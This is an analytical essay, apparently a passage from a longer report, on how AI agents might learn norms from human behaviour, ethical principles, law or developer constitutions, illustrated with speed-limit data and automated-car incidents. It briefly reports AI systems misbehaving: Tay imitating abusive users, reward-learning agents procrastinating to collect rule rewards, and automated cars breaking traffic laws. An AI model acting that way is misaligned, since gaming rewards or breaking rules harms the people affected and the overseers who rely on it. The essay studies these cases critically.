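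An engineer who has an agent drive at 35 mph because 70 in 100 drivers do so makes this mistake, and so does one who chooses 30 mph because people rate that speed at 0.9, even though the second conclusion is more appealing. Kim and colleagues' argument explicitly covers preferences, survey results and what people say about values, so better raters or a larger survey would not help.

The argument does not rule out learning what a group's norms are. A learner that concludes "people here condemn littering" has drawn a factual conclusion from factual evidence. The gap appears only when the engineer has the agent act on that conclusion, because the engineer then assumes that the agent ought to follow the group's norms.

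### Adding the missing premise

The engineer can state that assumption openly:

- People approve of driving at 30 mph on this road.
- An agent ought to do what people approve of.
- Therefore, the agent ought to drive at 30 mph on this road.

This argument is valid, so the question is whether its second premise is true. Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, "machines ought to have our values", and agree that adding it makes such an argument valid. They reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also argue that it is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

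These are good objections to copying conduct but much weaker ones to following approval. People generally disapprove of cheating, so an agent that followed their approval would avoid it. And when people reject the values they see in others, they are expressing disapproval, which the agent should respect under the second premise.

Kim and colleagues make a better objection elsewhere in their paper, where they discuss the Moral Machine. This website has collected over 30 million answers from people in more than 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. One group of researchers treated the answers as votes, gave more points to the options that people ranked higher, and took the option with the most points as the right one. Kim and colleagues reply that majorities can be badly wrong. For example, Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

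People who defend approval as the standard could amend the premise to "do what people would approve of if they were informed and impartial". That is more plausible, but no survey measures it directly. The more the premise corrects for people's ignorance and prejudice, the less we can determine what the agent should do from a record of what people actually approve of.

Principles chosen by philosophers need a defense too. The is-ought argument shows that engineers need a moral premise, but it isn't a reason to choose "be honest" over "do what people approve of".

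### Mimetic, anchored and hybrid alignment

Kim and colleagues call an approach mimetic if it imitates what people do, prefer or say. An anchored approach ties the machine's behavior to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is. A hybrid approach is anchored but also uses facts about people.

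Their main example of the mimetic approach is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its users. The users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to write similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within a day.

A robot wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers did much better. It watched pedestrians, learned that they kept to the right, and did the same. Kim and colleagues say this worked because the pedestrians behaved well, and that on a crowded New York street the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people. They classify the wheelchair as hybrid because Johnson and Kuipers had chosen a setting where people behaved ethically.

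This makes the hybrid category very broad. By this reasoning, methods are also hybrid when engineers choose good behavior for the agent to copy by selecting exemplary drivers or discarding demonstrations that people rate below 0.5. The anchor in these methods is a judgment that the engineers may never have written down.

The wheelchair example also shows why a machine needs to observe people. It can't work out which side to keep to from a principle such as "don't obstruct people", because that depends on what the people around it do.

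### The stolen watch

Kim and colleagues propose testing an agent's reasons for consistency, to avoid relying on people's moral intuitions. If a set of reasons justifies an action for one agent, it must justify the same action for anyone else to whom the reasons apply. Their generalization principle therefore says that an agent should be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them and the reasons would still hold.

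Suppose someone sees watches on open display in a shop and plans to steal one. The plan has three parts:

- C₁: the person would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- C₂: the person can get away with stealing it.
- A: the person steals it.

The plan is ethical only if the would-be thief, a, can rationally believe that all of this could be true together:

C₁(a) and C₂(a) and A(a), and every person x for whom C₁(x) and C₂(x) hold acts on them by doing A(x)

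If everyone stole in these circumstances, the shop would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it. C₂ would then be false, so the plan fails the test without anyone having to say that stealing is wrong.

The result depends on how the agent describes its reasons. A thief might claim to steal only from this shop on Tuesdays, which few other people would ever be able to do. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. For example, the plan refers to any item in a shop, because it doesn't matter that the item is a watch. But a neural network that has learned to imitate people has no list of its reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest checking a machine's instructions one at a time, with the network's outputs among the reasons, but they do not build such a system.

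To apply the test, someone also has to judge facts, such as whether shops would add security. Kim and colleagues suggest that a poll could give a first approximation. They also use two other principles, which require an agent to respect other people's ethical plans and to choose the permissible option that creates the most welfare. To apply these, one must know what people consent to and prefer.

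### Learning the right norms by luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes a different argument, which is that getting all norms from other people is unreliable. A system that does this will have good norms only if the people it learns from happen to teach it good ones. Tay would have become kind if its users had taught it kindness, but it could not tell good lessons from bad ones.

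Olson (2025) turns this into a proof in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, using an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever people tell him. His friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and by coincidence they are right. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know that the moon is made of cheese, because he would have believed his friends even if they had been wrong. A scientist who had tested the moon with instruments would know that it is made of cheese.

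According to Olson, someone's true belief is lucky if they could easily have formed a false one by the same method. Suppose it is true that harming others is wrong, and a machine learns this from people's labels. Those people could have been trolls, or joking, or tired, and given the opposite labels. The same machine would then have learned that harming others is acceptable, so its true belief is lucky. The proof assumes that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes, which many philosophers dispute.

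It also assumes that the labels could easily have been wrong, but whether that is true depends on where they come from. If each rater independently mislabels an action 20 percent of the time, the majority of 11 raters will be wrong about 1.2 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 raters less than once in a billion times. With enough raters, then, luck affects the labels mainly through mistakes the raters share, such as a common prejudice.

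Olson's remedy is to give the agent a few very general moral axioms, which it combines with its knowledge of the world:

Harming people is wrong + driving drunk harms people → driving drunk is wrong

The agent first tries to derive a norm from its axioms, and accepts what other people believe only if it can't. If everyone around it said that drunk driving was fine, it would record this as a fact about them and still refuse to drive drunk. It could still learn from them to wear a suit to a meeting, which no moral axiom implies. In a video game where drunk driving hurt nobody, the derivation would fail, as it should. (Olson and Forbus have tested a system with axioms of this kind.)

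How well the axioms protect the agent depends on its factual knowledge. If people convinced it that drunk drivers never hurt anyone, it could no longer derive the rule against drunk driving and might accept theirs instead. Olson answers that an agent with sensors can check facts for itself, whereas no sensor can detect that something is morally wrong. Even so, it is often hard to tell whether an action counts as harm. Olson admits, for instance, that the axiom against harm would need refining to allow a surgeon to cut into a willing patient.

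Somebody also has to write the axioms, and that person's opinion is as much a fact about people as a Twitter user's. Olson replies that a few abstract axioms depend less on one society's outlook than thousands of specific labels do, and are easier for other people to inspect. This reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it, as Olson more or less concedes.

### Taking norms from the law

Developers can avoid relying on a programmer's moral opinions by using laws, which a society has already written down. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even if the people they work for tell them to. Earlier proposals often had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. Today's language models can read laws in ordinary language, so an agent could work from a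 much larger body of law and look up changes as they happen.

The main argument O'Keefe and colleagues give for using the law is that it is legitimate. They think that people of any political persuasion have reason to worry when a small group of developers chooses an AI system's values. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini image generator portrayed "1943 German soldiers" as racially diverse, after Google had adjusted it to show a wider range of people. Critics worried that AI products reflected the political views of the companies' employees. In a republic, by contrast, elected representatives make the laws and courts can review them. People also agree more about where to find the law than about where to find the right ethical theory.

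However, the law doesn't cover many norms. It doesn't require diners to return their trays, for example. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the law as a minimum that other approaches should add to. They also point out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. Laws written for people may not cover such cases.

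Strict obedience can be harmful too, as the Paris taxi drivers' protests show. Kolt and colleagues add that legislators expect the authorities to enforce most laws only partially. O'Keefe and colleagues say that obeying every law may be too burdensome, and that an agent should probably sometimes be able to do things it predicts may be unlawful. Their proposal therefore doesn't settle whether an agent must always keep to 30 on the example road.

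Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. But a system that chose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard for judging national laws. The agent needs a standard beyond the law of the place where it operates.

Even a good law needs interpreting. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one option, in which the agent predicts how a court would rule, ignoring any chance that it could bribe the judge or hide evidence. This would not always work, because many legal questions never reach a court. Where it does work, the agent is again learning from a record of human behavior, in this case judges' past decisions.

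### Constitutions written by developers

AI companies also write their own rules for their models. OpenAI has a "model spec", and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. Anthropic published the first version in 2023, with principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Claude had trouble applying these principles to situations they didn't cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026).

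In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a longer document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes this as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though the document keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce example data and to rank Claude's possible responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be, but says that Claude's behavior might not always live up to it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

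Explaining the reasons behind a rule should help a model handle cases the rule doesn't cover, because the model can consider the rule's purpose. It also leaves more to the model's judgment. Kolt and colleagues note that the first constitution contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on choosing between them, a problem the new version is meant to correct. OpenAI's model spec ranks its rules in a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts. Kolt and colleagues think that hard choices between values remain, and that a principle such as "uphold fairness" needs far more worked cases, of the kind courts have produced over centuries, than the few OpenAI provides.

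The most serious objection, made by Kolt and colleagues, is that companies choose their principles with too little public input or scrutiny. Anthropic published its constitution in full, but wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany argues that the company should therefore have made a version better suited to the public.

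*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects something similar in law, with AI agents helping to write the rules that govern them. If so, even written norms may come partly from systems that learned from human behavior.

### Norms as ranked objectives

Engineers can also write norms in formal logic and build them into an agent's training. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan's method for doing this with agents that learn by trial and error. A restraining bolt is a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. Other researchers developed the original version of the method, which gave the agent an extra reward whenever its behavior satisfied a rule.

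This causes trouble with conditional rules, such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". In logic, that rule also counts as satisfied when there are no pedestrians. Suppose a car earns a tenth of a point for every second it satisfies the rule. It could collect 10 points by idling on an empty street for 100 seconds, and might learn to delay arriving. Neufeld and colleagues showed that in some scenarios the agent either procrastinates like this or ignores the norm, whatever rewards the engineer chooses. They switched to penalties for violations, so that an agent gains nothing from a rule that doesn't currently apply.

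In the newest version, called ordered normative restraining bolts, each norm is a separate objective and the engineer ranks the norms by priority. An algorithm then calculates how large each penalty must be. The researchers proved that if an agent learns the best behavior under these penalties, it will violate the norms as little as possible, with priority for the highest-ranked ones. On the 30 mph road, where driving at 35 was worth 1 unit of reward and driving at 40 was worth 2, any penalty above 2 units per violation would make 30 the best speed.

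They tested the method in a simple simulated world where an agent collects resources. One norm was to avoid dangerous areas, and another, with higher priority, was to reach a market by a deadline. The agent entered a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing a dangerous area again, but it took the safe route.

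The method can also handle rules about what to do after breaking another rule. For example, a driver should keep at least 10 meters from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind gets closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. An ordinary safety constraint may give no useful guidance after a violation, but this method can give each rule its own penalty.

The guarantee covers only the norms and rankings that the engineer supplies. A wrong ranking would produce an agent that reliably does the wrong thing. The engineer also has to define terms such as "dangerous area", which is easy on a grid with colored squares but hard on a street.

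### Why most proposals end up as hybrids

An agent needs facts about people before it can apply written norms. Kim and colleagues give the example of a driver who enters a stream of traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers consider this wrong. In others they expect it and make room, so a driver there can act on the reason "people here accept this" and traffic will keep moving. The same principle permits the maneuver in one city and may forbid it in another, so the agent has to learn what local drivers accept. Kim and colleagues insist that the agent uses popular opinion only as a fact and does not adopt it as its ethics.

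Language models also depend on people for their concepts. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text. A constitution can require a model to be honest, but the model learns what counts as honest largely from how people have used the word.

Hybrids differ over what happens when a principle and a practice conflict. Olson's axioms override what people believe. Under Kim and colleagues' approach, a practice can change what a principle requires, possibly enough to permit some speeding. A driver might do 35 in a 30 mph zone because it saves time and because police and other drivers tolerate the extra 5 mph. Most drivers already act on these reasons and the reasons still hold, so the plan seems to pass the generalization test that the watch thief failed. It might still fail the principle of respecting other people's plans, since the people who live along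 the road may not have accepted the custom, even if drivers have. The agent would have to ask the residents to find out.

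## Are tolerated violations errors or part of the norm?

When a driver goes 35 mph on a 30 mph road, an agent should treat the extra 5 mph as a mistake if the norm is the posted limit, but should probably copy it if the norm is whatever speed other people accept. A third possibility is that people allow one another some latitude they would not allow a machine. Driving is a good test of these readings because the legal limit is posted and researchers have measured both what drivers do and what they approve of.

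### What American drivers do and say

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring organization AAA, surveys drivers every year. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, report the latest answers, from 2,699 people who had driven in the previous 30 days:

| | 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 10 mph over on a residential street |
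|---|---|---|
| Did it in the past 30 days | 48% | 37% |
| Say people important to them would disapprove | 83% | 90% |
| Call it very or extremely dangerous | 48% | 61% |
| Think police are likely to catch a driver who does it | 62% | 44% |

The first two rows must overlap because 48 and 83 percent add up to 131, so at least 31 percent of drivers sped on a freeway even though they thought people important to them would disapprove. On residential streets, the minimum is about a quarter.

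The survey asked what other people would think, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. An earlier AAA survey asked drivers for their own view. According to Claims Journal (2015), 44 percent of drivers had recently gone at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, and 65 percent called this completely unacceptable. At least 9 percent of drivers had therefore done something they called completely unacceptable. The figures for running red lights (36 and 73 percent) give the same minimum.

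Admitting to speeding in the past month also doesn't mean speeding on most trips. Only 13 percent of drivers in the 2025 survey said they drove 15 mph over the limit on freeways regularly or fairly often. A roadside sensor counts each passing car, so it records people who speed every day far more often than people who sped once.

A larger AAA study, *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), surveyed over 16,000 drivers and held eight focus groups with another 58. Drivers generally thought speed limits were appropriate but often did not think strict compliance was necessary, and many in the focus groups accepted speeds of up to about 10 mph over. The apparent conflict with the annual survey may come partly from the speeds that survey asks about, which are at or above the highest that drivers seem to accept. Neither of its questions covers a driver who is 5 mph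 over.

### What each learner does on the 30 mph road

The disagreement over the extra 5 mph greatly affects what an agent learns. On the example road, 70 of 100 cars drive at 35 mph and the other 30 drive at 30 mph.

| Source of the norm | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Drives at 35 on 70% of trips |
| Constraint inference that allows no violations | Infers a limit of 35, the fastest speed in the record |
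| Rule inference that allows for lapses | Can hardly tell whether a 30 mph rule exists |
| Police stops | Infers a limit wherever the stops begin |
| Approval weighting | Speeds on 34% of trips if people rate 35 mph at 0.2, or 67% if they rate it at 0.8 |
| Exemplary drivers | Drives at 30, if the chosen drivers always do |
| The written law | Drives at 30 |

Scobee and Sastry's version of constraint inference is very sensitive to extreme cases because it rules out a limit after one violation. If a single car had passed at 60 mph, the method could not infer any limit below 60.

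Allowing for lapses avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose drivers choose only between 30 and 35 mph, going 35 is worth 1 more unit of reward, and a rule against it subtracts w units. The noisily rational formula gives

P(30 mph) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − w))

With no rule, w is 0 and 27 percent of drivers would go 30 anyway. The share in the record is 30 percent, which a w of about 0.15 fits best. The 100 passages are only 1.27 times as likely under this very weak rule as under no rule, so a learner that began with 50 percent confidence in the rule would rise to 56 percent.

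More data would help if the learner knew exactly how much drivers valued their time. With 1,000 passages in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 11. But if going 35 is worth 0.85 units instead of 1, the hypothesis that there is no rule predicts the 30 percent perfectly, and even a million passages would not reveal a rule.

The learner does even worse if drivers could also have gone 40 mph, for a reward of 2. A fixed penalty for breaking the 30 mph rule would be the same at 35 and 40, so drivers who broke the rule should have chosen 40 over 35 by about 2.7 to 1. A limit of 35 explains why nobody drove at 40 better than a 30 mph rule with a fixed penalty does, so even a learner that allows for lapses can again infer that the limit is 35.

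Police stops might suggest an even higher limit. Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers typically expect enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, depending on the type of road. If drivers are right about this road, an agent that learned only from tickets would infer a limit of at least 40 mph, which is faster than anyone in the record drove.

Approval ratings depend on how the question is worded. People may rate "speeding" 0.2 but "35 mph on this road" 0.8. With the higher rating, weighting by approval would hardly change the agent's behavior, and a cutoff at 0.5 would remove no passages.

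### Drivers who fail by their own standard

The best evidence that speeding is a lapse is that some drivers speed even though they condemn it. The 2015 figures show that at least 9 percent of drivers do this, and the true share could be much larger.

Many drivers also apparently describe speeds that they drive themselves as "too fast." In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 91 percent said other drivers in their neighborhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes, but about 50 percent said they drove at about the same speed as other drivers and 19 percent said they drove faster.

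Participants in the focus groups described a conflict between a duty to obey traffic laws and other motives, such as saving time, showing skill or relieving boredom. They also justified speeding by playing down the consequences, blaming traffic or other drivers, or arguing that speeding was safer than obeying the limit. Steinbach and colleagues call this moral disengagement. These excuses suggest that participants didn't consider speeding acceptable, since people don't usually need excuses for behavior they approve of.

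But some of these excuses may be sincere. In the national survey, 49 percent agreed that it was safer for them to drive with the flow of traffic than to obey the limit. A driver who believes this and keeps up with traffic isn't failing by their own standard, even if the belief is wrong.

If speeding were mostly a lapse, we would expect drivers to welcome help avoiding it. Intelligent speed assistance warns drivers who exceed the limit or prevents them from exceeding it. More than half of drivers would accept the mildest version in their own car, but only about a quarter would accept the strictest, a limiter they could not override. In the focus groups, supporters valued the technology as a tool for keeping to the limit, while opponents mistrusted it or thought it took away their freedom. These results are compatible with a large minority of drivers wanting to comply but struggling to, but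 they don't suggest that most drivers see themselves this way.

Drivers' reasons for slowing down also don't show whether they think speeding is wrong. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details 'Growing Acceptance' of Speeding* lists the top three as avoiding a ticket (79 percent), avoiding a crash (72 percent) and bad weather (60 percent). Someone can have all of these reasons without thinking that driving 35 mph in a 30 mph zone is wrong.

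### A norm that is laxer than the sign

Many drivers use the word "speeding" only for speeds well above the limit. *Study Finds Speeding Is The New Limit*, Albert Garcia's article about an AAA study, reports that drivers started to use the word at roughly 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, rural highways and arterial roads, and at 78 mph on an urban highway with a limit of 70. It also reports that 79 percent of drivers admit to speeding at least occasionally. According to AAA's press release on the study (2026), three in ten agree that "no one actually drives the speed limit".

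On this evidence, many drivers recognize a norm that allows 35 mph on the example road but not 45 mph. The agent that copies 35 would then be learning the norm correctly, while the one that always drives at 30 would be following the sign but not the norm.

Most drivers in the AAA study would choose limits only slightly above the ones they expected, and about one in five would raise them by at least 10 percent, which on a 30 mph road means 33 mph or more. So people can accept driving 40 mph on that road without wanting a 40 mph sign. Perhaps they treat the posted limit as a starting point and add some leeway. In that case, if a city changed the sign to 40, drivers might go 50.

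*Speed Limit* (2023) instead argues that widespread violations should prompt authorities to re-examine the limit. If other considerations make the existing limit necessary, it recommends more enforcement rather than just larger fines. Otherwise, if there have been few crashes, it argues that raising the limit might be reasonable because drivers have shown that the road allows higher speeds. But few crashes at 35 mph under a 30 mph limit are not evidence that the road would be safe at the speeds drivers would choose under a higher limit.

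There are two other reasons not to treat the drivers' norm as settling what an agent should do. The first is that the norm may rest partly on copying. Steinbach and colleagues found that people judge whether another driver is speeding partly by whether that driver is keeping pace with traffic, and a line of cars moving together can meet that standard at any speed. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who perceived more risky driving in their neighborhood were also more likely to report doing it. This is only a correlation, but it fits Scott's description of drivers who settle on a speed by watching one another.

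The other reason is that drivers are not the only people affected. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that speeding played a part in almost 30 percent of traffic deaths in 2023. Both AAA surveys asked licensed drivers, so they provide little evidence of what children, or adults who don't drive, would accept on their street.

Drivers also disagree among themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) divides them into five groups:

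- **Strict Compliance Advocates (21%)** see safe driving as part of being a good person.
- **Safety-Focused Realists (14%)** don't think the rewards of speeding are worth the risks.
- **Principled Pragmatists (26%)** think that rules matter but so does context.
- **Tolerant but Non-Compliant Drivers (23%)** think that everyone speeds and it usually isn't a big deal.
- **Autonomy-First Drivers (16%)** think that drivers should decide how fast to go.

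The first two groups, 35 percent of drivers, would probably call 35 mph a violation, though some might excuse it. The last two, 39 percent, probably wouldn't mind it. For the pragmatists, the answer depends on the road, the weather and the traffic. A single tolerance of "10 mph over" wouldn't describe any of these groups well.

The pragmatists' view fits with research on how people assign blame. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) found that people judge someone more culpable for violating a law's spirit, or perceived intention, beyond any breach of its letter. This can happen even when the person has technically complied. An agent that drove past a crowd of children at exactly the 30 mph limit could therefore be blameworthy. To learn this norm, the agent needs to know what the limit is for, not just how many miles per hour over it are tolerated.

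### When programmers enforced the speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much of a speed limit's meaning is in the written rule by asking 52 programmers to automate its enforcement. Each programmer independently wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, using data from a sensor in a car on an hour-long commute and a list of the speed limits along the route.

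According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task. One group was instructed to implement "the letter of the law". Others had a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the programmers' main choice as whether to follow the letter of the law and penalize every violation, or follow its intent and tolerate minor ones.

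Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that programs given the same speeds and limits issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver stays over the limit for ten minutes. A program that tickets every reading would issue 600 tickets. A program that treats the whole stretch as one offense would issue one, and a program that tolerates small excesses might issue none.

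Part of this variation comes from gaps in the law, which was not written for continuous measurement. A police officer with a speed gun records one speed at one moment and never has to decide how many offenses a ten-minute drive contains. The rest of the variation comes from leniency. Some students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would, since most officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket.

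After the experiment, the researchers asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that used their programs. All but one said no, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exemption for herself. Even people who had just coded the rule did not want it applied to them without discretion. This supports the view that the working norm is laxer than the written one, although the students may also have disliked constant surveillance or doubted that their programs worked.

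In the experiment, the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. Engineers who tell a car to "obey the limit" have to decide whether that counts as a violation, and whether the car should aim for 28 mph to be safe. Practical Ethics takes the hills as a reason for a small buffer zone. That reason applies to machines too, but it justifies only as much leeway as the speed control needs, not cruising at 35.

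### Latitude for people but not for machines

Legislators may also have expected imperfect enforcement when they set speed limits. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that many laws contain "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, it should keep human judgment and inefficiency in the others. For instance, a camera might record every speeding car while a person still decides which drivers to fine.

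*Inside Baseball* (2026) reviews legal scholars' reasons for not enforcing even clear rules to the letter. Disobedience is sometimes productive, emergencies call for human judgment, and social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking. Work-to-rule protests by taxi drivers and dockworkers illustrate the last reason.

Most of these arguments are about people whom a machine punishes or restrains. To see whether they also allow a machine to speed, we have to take them one at a time:

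- **Freedom.** Hartzog and colleagues think people should be able to choose to obey the law, and sometimes to break it in protest, as Martin Luther King Jr. did. An automated car that speeds on an ordinary commute isn't exercising that freedom. Its passenger might be, but only if the passenger chose the speed.
- **Limited resources.** Police ignore small excesses partly because they have more serious offenses to deal with. This explains why a violation goes unpunished but doesn't give anyone, human or machine, a reason to commit it.
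- **Emergencies.** An injured passenger needs to reach a hospital just as quickly in an automated car. This is an argument for an exception in emergencies, which an engineer could write into the system or leave to the passenger.
- **Traffic flow.** If a slow car in fast traffic is dangerous, it is dangerous whoever drives it. This is the best argument for letting an automated car exceed the limit, but it depends on evidence about crashes, and the 49 percent who think the flow is safer could be mistaken.

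So the case for giving people latitude applies only partly to machines, and the scale of automated fleets is an argument against extending it. A person who speeds decides for one car, but a company that permits speeding decides for its whole fleet. Because drivers judge speed by the surrounding traffic, thousands of automated cars at 35 mph would help keep human drivers at that speed, while thousands at 30 might slow them down.

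Direct evidence on whether the public wants automated cars to speed would be more useful than these arguments, but the AAA studies offer only indirect evidence, from questions about limiting human drivers. Respondents were more accepting of speed assistance in the cars of certain other people, such as younger, older and professional drivers and proven offenders, than in their own. Zhang and Steinbach found that 72 percent of drivers would require people convicted of serious speeding offenses to use a device that stops them from exceeding the limit. Many people are thus willing to be stricter with other drivers than with themselves, and they might well treat an automated car as another driver. But someone riding in an automated car might feel about its speed the way drivers feel about their own.

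When presenting the ticket experiment, Hartzog said that perfect prevention is even more problematic than perfect enforcement. A driver who is sure to be fined can still speed to the hospital and pay the fine, but a passenger in a car that cannot exceed 30 mph does not have that option.

### What automated cars do

Some automated cars break traffic laws, but this is evidence about learning from people only if the cars learned the behavior from human driving. Engineers may instead have programmed it, or the cars may have malfunctioned.

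Tesla's rolling stops are a clear example of a violation that engineers programmed rather than one the car learned from recordings of human drivers. The feature, which led to a recall in 2022, let cars pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The engineers may have been imitating human drivers when they chose these conditions. NHTSA did not accept common human practice as an excuse, although police often tolerate rolling stops by human drivers.

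Drivers may not realize how common rolling stops are. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 47 percent said other drivers in their neighborhood always or almost always came to a complete stop at stop signs. That is hard to reconcile with the Tesla executive's figure of 0.5 percent, even allowing for different ways of counting. An engineer who wants to know what people do should therefore measure their behavior rather than ask them about it.

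It became harder to identify where the behavior came from once Tesla's Full Self-Driving software began to imitate human drivers, using clips that Tesla staff had selected. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating the software after reports that it had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 28 percent of drivers admitted to recently running a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, so a system could in principle learn this from people. Driving toward oncoming traffic isn't tolerated anywhere, so it more likely resulted from an error in perception or planning.

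Woodard's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reported in November 2026 on a study in which Tesla's system overtook bicycles, exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. The headline compares this to human driving, and the network could have learned to speed from people. But a car that misidentifies a 30 mph sign as 50 will also speed, without having learned any human habit. To separate the two causes, investigators would need to know which limit the car had detected. If it correctly detected 30 and still drove at 35, it might be imitating people or following a speed setting.

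Other incidents have little to do with human habits. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes several involving Waymo's driverless taxis. On July 4, 2026, after several of the cars reportedly had technical trouble near the Golden Gate Bridge, at least one, with two passengers inside, drove over an exploding firework. In Austin, as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. Most human drivers would have moved aside, so learning more from them might have helped.

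DeGeurin writes that driverless cars and human drivers are in "two different legal realities" as police and states work out how to penalize the companies. An officer can give a speeding human a ticket or a warning, but a driverless car has no driver to receive either. California legislators passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to address this. From July 2026, it lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department.

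These notices could eventually provide better evidence about latitude than any survey. If police issue them to driverless cars for going 35 in a 30 mph zone but let human drivers pass at the same speed, they are reserving the extra 5 mph for people. If they ignore both, the tolerance applies to whoever is driving on that road.

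## Does filtering by approval remove biased practices?

If people rate each decision separately and an agent learns only from the ones they accept, a bias that is visible only across many decisions will usually survive. Raters can object to speeding when they see a single recording of a car passing a 30 mph sign at 35. But a manager's rejection of one qualified applicant doesn't look wrong, because employers turn down many qualified applicants. The manager may still be rejecting Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same qualifications. Whether another method could remove this bias depends on where it comes from.

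### Three sources of bias

Some people discriminate in ways that their own principles forbid. In a study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, male students, half of them Black and half white, used fictitious résumés to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. Employers called back 17 percent of the white applicants who appeared to have a drug conviction and 5 percent of the Black ones, according to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*. Months later, in a telephone survey, more than 60 percent of the same employers said they were likely to hire an applicant with a drug conviction, regardless of race.

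In other cases the group approves of discrimination. In a Pew survey of 34 countries, reported in Axios' *Global poll* (2020), the vast majority of people wanted women to have the same rights as men, but majorities in many countries thought men should have priority when jobs are scarce. More than 40 percent of people worldwide think men make better business executives, according to UNDP's *A Decade of Stagnation* (2023).

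People's prejudices also closely follow what their group accepts. In a study described in Undark, some participants rated 105 social groups, including Black people, feminists and drunk drivers, and others judged how acceptable it was to feel negatively about each one. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was as high as 0.96, according to *Social norms and social influence* (McDonald and Crandall, 2015). Part of this correlation probably comes from groups such as drunk drivers, whom most people feel free to dislike. Still, raters from a prejudiced community will probably approve of many of the prejudices its members act on.

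Finally, a practice can discriminate through a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that reflects past unfairness. If a company used to hire only men and now prefers friends of its current staff, it will probably interview mostly men, even if nobody there wants to exclude women.

The proposed sources of norms differ in which of these biases they could correct:

| | People break their own principles | The group approves of discrimination | A proxy carries past discrimination |
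|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Only if someone notices and can complain | No | Rarely |
| **Approval ratings** | If raters can compare applicants | Only if raters come from outside the group | Only if raters know the proxy's effects |
| **Exemplary people** | If their decisions are fair overall | Not if the group chooses them | Not if they rely on the same proxy |
| **Stated principles** | If someone measures compliance | If the principle doesn't come from the group | If the principle covers effects as well as intentions |

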